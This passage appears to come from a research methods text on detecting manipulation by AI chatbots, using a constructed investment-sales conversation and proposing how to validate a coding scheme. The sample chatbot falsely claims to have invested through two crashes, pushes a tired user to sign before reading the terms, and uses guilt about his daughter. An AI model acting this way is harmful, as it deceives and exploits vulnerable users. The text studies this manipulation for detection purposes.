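The man writes in the fifth turn that he is tired and wants to sleep on it. The chatbot correctly tells him, "The joining fee rises from £5 to £15 on Friday, so you have until then to think." It then adds, "You're here now, though, so let's set it up tonight, and you can read the terms tomorrow. If you pick the slow fund, your daughter will know you didn't think she was worth the risk."

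The table gives the main appeal of each passage. A coder could add others, such as logos for the reminder about sleep.

| Passage | Main appeal | Accurate? | Bears on the decision? | Source and aim open? | Still persuades if seen through? | One of the eight cues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in a bad year | Logos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The commission | Ethos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
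| Last year's lost sleep | Pathos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three years of gains | Logos | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Investing through two crashes | Ethos | No | Only if true | No | No | No |
| The joining fee | Kairos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly urgency |
| Reading the terms tomorrow | Kairos | Nothing to check | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The daughter's worth | Pathos | No | No | Yes | No | Guilt |

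Each appeal has one honest use and one suspect use. The statement about three years of gains passes every question except the last: it is true and relevant, but someone who learned why the chatbot started counting three years ago would be much less impressed. The chatbot's claim that it invested through two crashes is false, because a language model has no savings to invest.

The suggestion to read the terms tomorrow is suspect because the man has just said that he is tired, and because he would be committing before he has the information he needs. It is suspect even though it contains no false statement and mentions no deadline. A researcher would need many conversations and a timing ratio, not just one such suggestion, to show that the chatbot targets tired users.

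The eight cues would pick up only one of the four suspect passages, the guilt appeal. They might also flag the joining fee, even though its deadline is real. But this example was built to illustrate how the two schemes differ, so it can't show how often the difference matters in real conversations.

The coding also depends on what the chatbot disclosed earlier. If it had never mentioned the commission, the statement about three years of gains would fail the question about openness too. Coders therefore have to consider the whole conversation when they answer that question, even though they record the answer for one sentence.

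### Validating the scheme

To test the scheme, researchers need texts that they already have good grounds to call honest or manipulative. Writers could produce 200 matched pairs, 50 for each appeal. The two texts in a pair would be about the same length and make the same appeal about the same decision, but one would be honest and the other manipulative. Some pairs could use identical wording with different fact sheets. For example, both texts could say that a joining fee rises on Friday, which would be true according to one fact sheet and false according to the other. These pairs would test whether coders use the facts or just react to urgent wording.

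The writers' intentions aren't enough to make a text manipulative, because definitions of manipulation conflict. A separate panel with access to the facts should judge each text, and researchers should separately analyse any text on which the panel disagrees.

Two people should then code every text without seeing each other's answers, and without knowing who wrote it or which version the writers meant to be honest. Nobody should code both texts in a pair. Researchers should calculate agreement separately for each appeal and each of the four questions, because an overall figure can hide low agreement on individual labels. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), two experts labelled persuasion techniques in 53 AI replies. Their kappa was 0.85 when the researchers pooled all decisions, but 0.60 when they averaged over techniques, which gives a rare technique as much weight as a common one.

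Using equal numbers of honest and manipulative texts also avoids a problem with kappa, which can be low despite high agreement when one label is very common. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), kappa was sometimes zero or undefined even though agreement was about 91%. Real conversations won't be so balanced, so the researchers would also need to code a random sample of them.

Researchers should finish revising the coding rules before they code the test set. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which examines the tactics of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment, reports a kappa of 0.84 between human coders on cognitive bias labels. The study's team had used the same evaluation set to revise their scheme, so they warn that their accuracy figures are an upper bound.

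High agreement between coders doesn't guarantee that their labels are correct. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) had an expert supervise people labelling 22 persuasion techniques in memes, and found that agreement alone was a poor guide to correctness. With matched texts, researchers can compare the coders' answers with the panel's as well as with each other's.

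The main comparison needs coders randomly assigned to three groups. One group uses only the eight cues, another uses only the four questions, and the third labels the appeals before answering the questions. All three must have the same fact sheets, or the scheme could perform better only because its coders knew more. A fourth group could judge whether each text is manipulative without using the cues or questions. When five students made this judgment for dialogues in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), their agreement was 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders.

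Researchers should report how many honest texts each group of coders wrongly flags, as well as how many manipulative texts it finds. Suppose coders with the eight cues flag 90 of the 200 manipulative texts and 20 of the 200 honest ones, while coders with the two-step scheme flag 150 and 50. The coders with the two-step scheme find 75% of the manipulative texts, compared with 45% for the other group, but they also wrongly flag 25% of the honest texts, compared with 10%.

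Those false alarms would matter more in real conversations, where manipulation is rarer. If 40 of 1,000 passages were manipulative, the eight cues would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 96, so 16% of the flags would be right. The two-step scheme would correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag 240, so 11% would be right. That might be acceptable to a regulator who wants a list of passages to examine by hand, but not to a researcher who wants to publish an uncorrected rate of manipulation.

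Coders can only imagine whether a sentence would still persuade readers who saw how it works, so this question needs its own experiment. Participants could read one of the texts and give their opinion on its topic. Half would then read an explanation of how the text was meant to persuade them, and everyone would give their opinion again. If coders are answering the question well, the explanation should weaken the effect of the texts they marked "no" much more than the effect of the others.

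Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the appeals are worth keeping. If coders who use only the four questions find as much manipulation with no more false alarms, researchers who only want to detect manipulation can skip step one.
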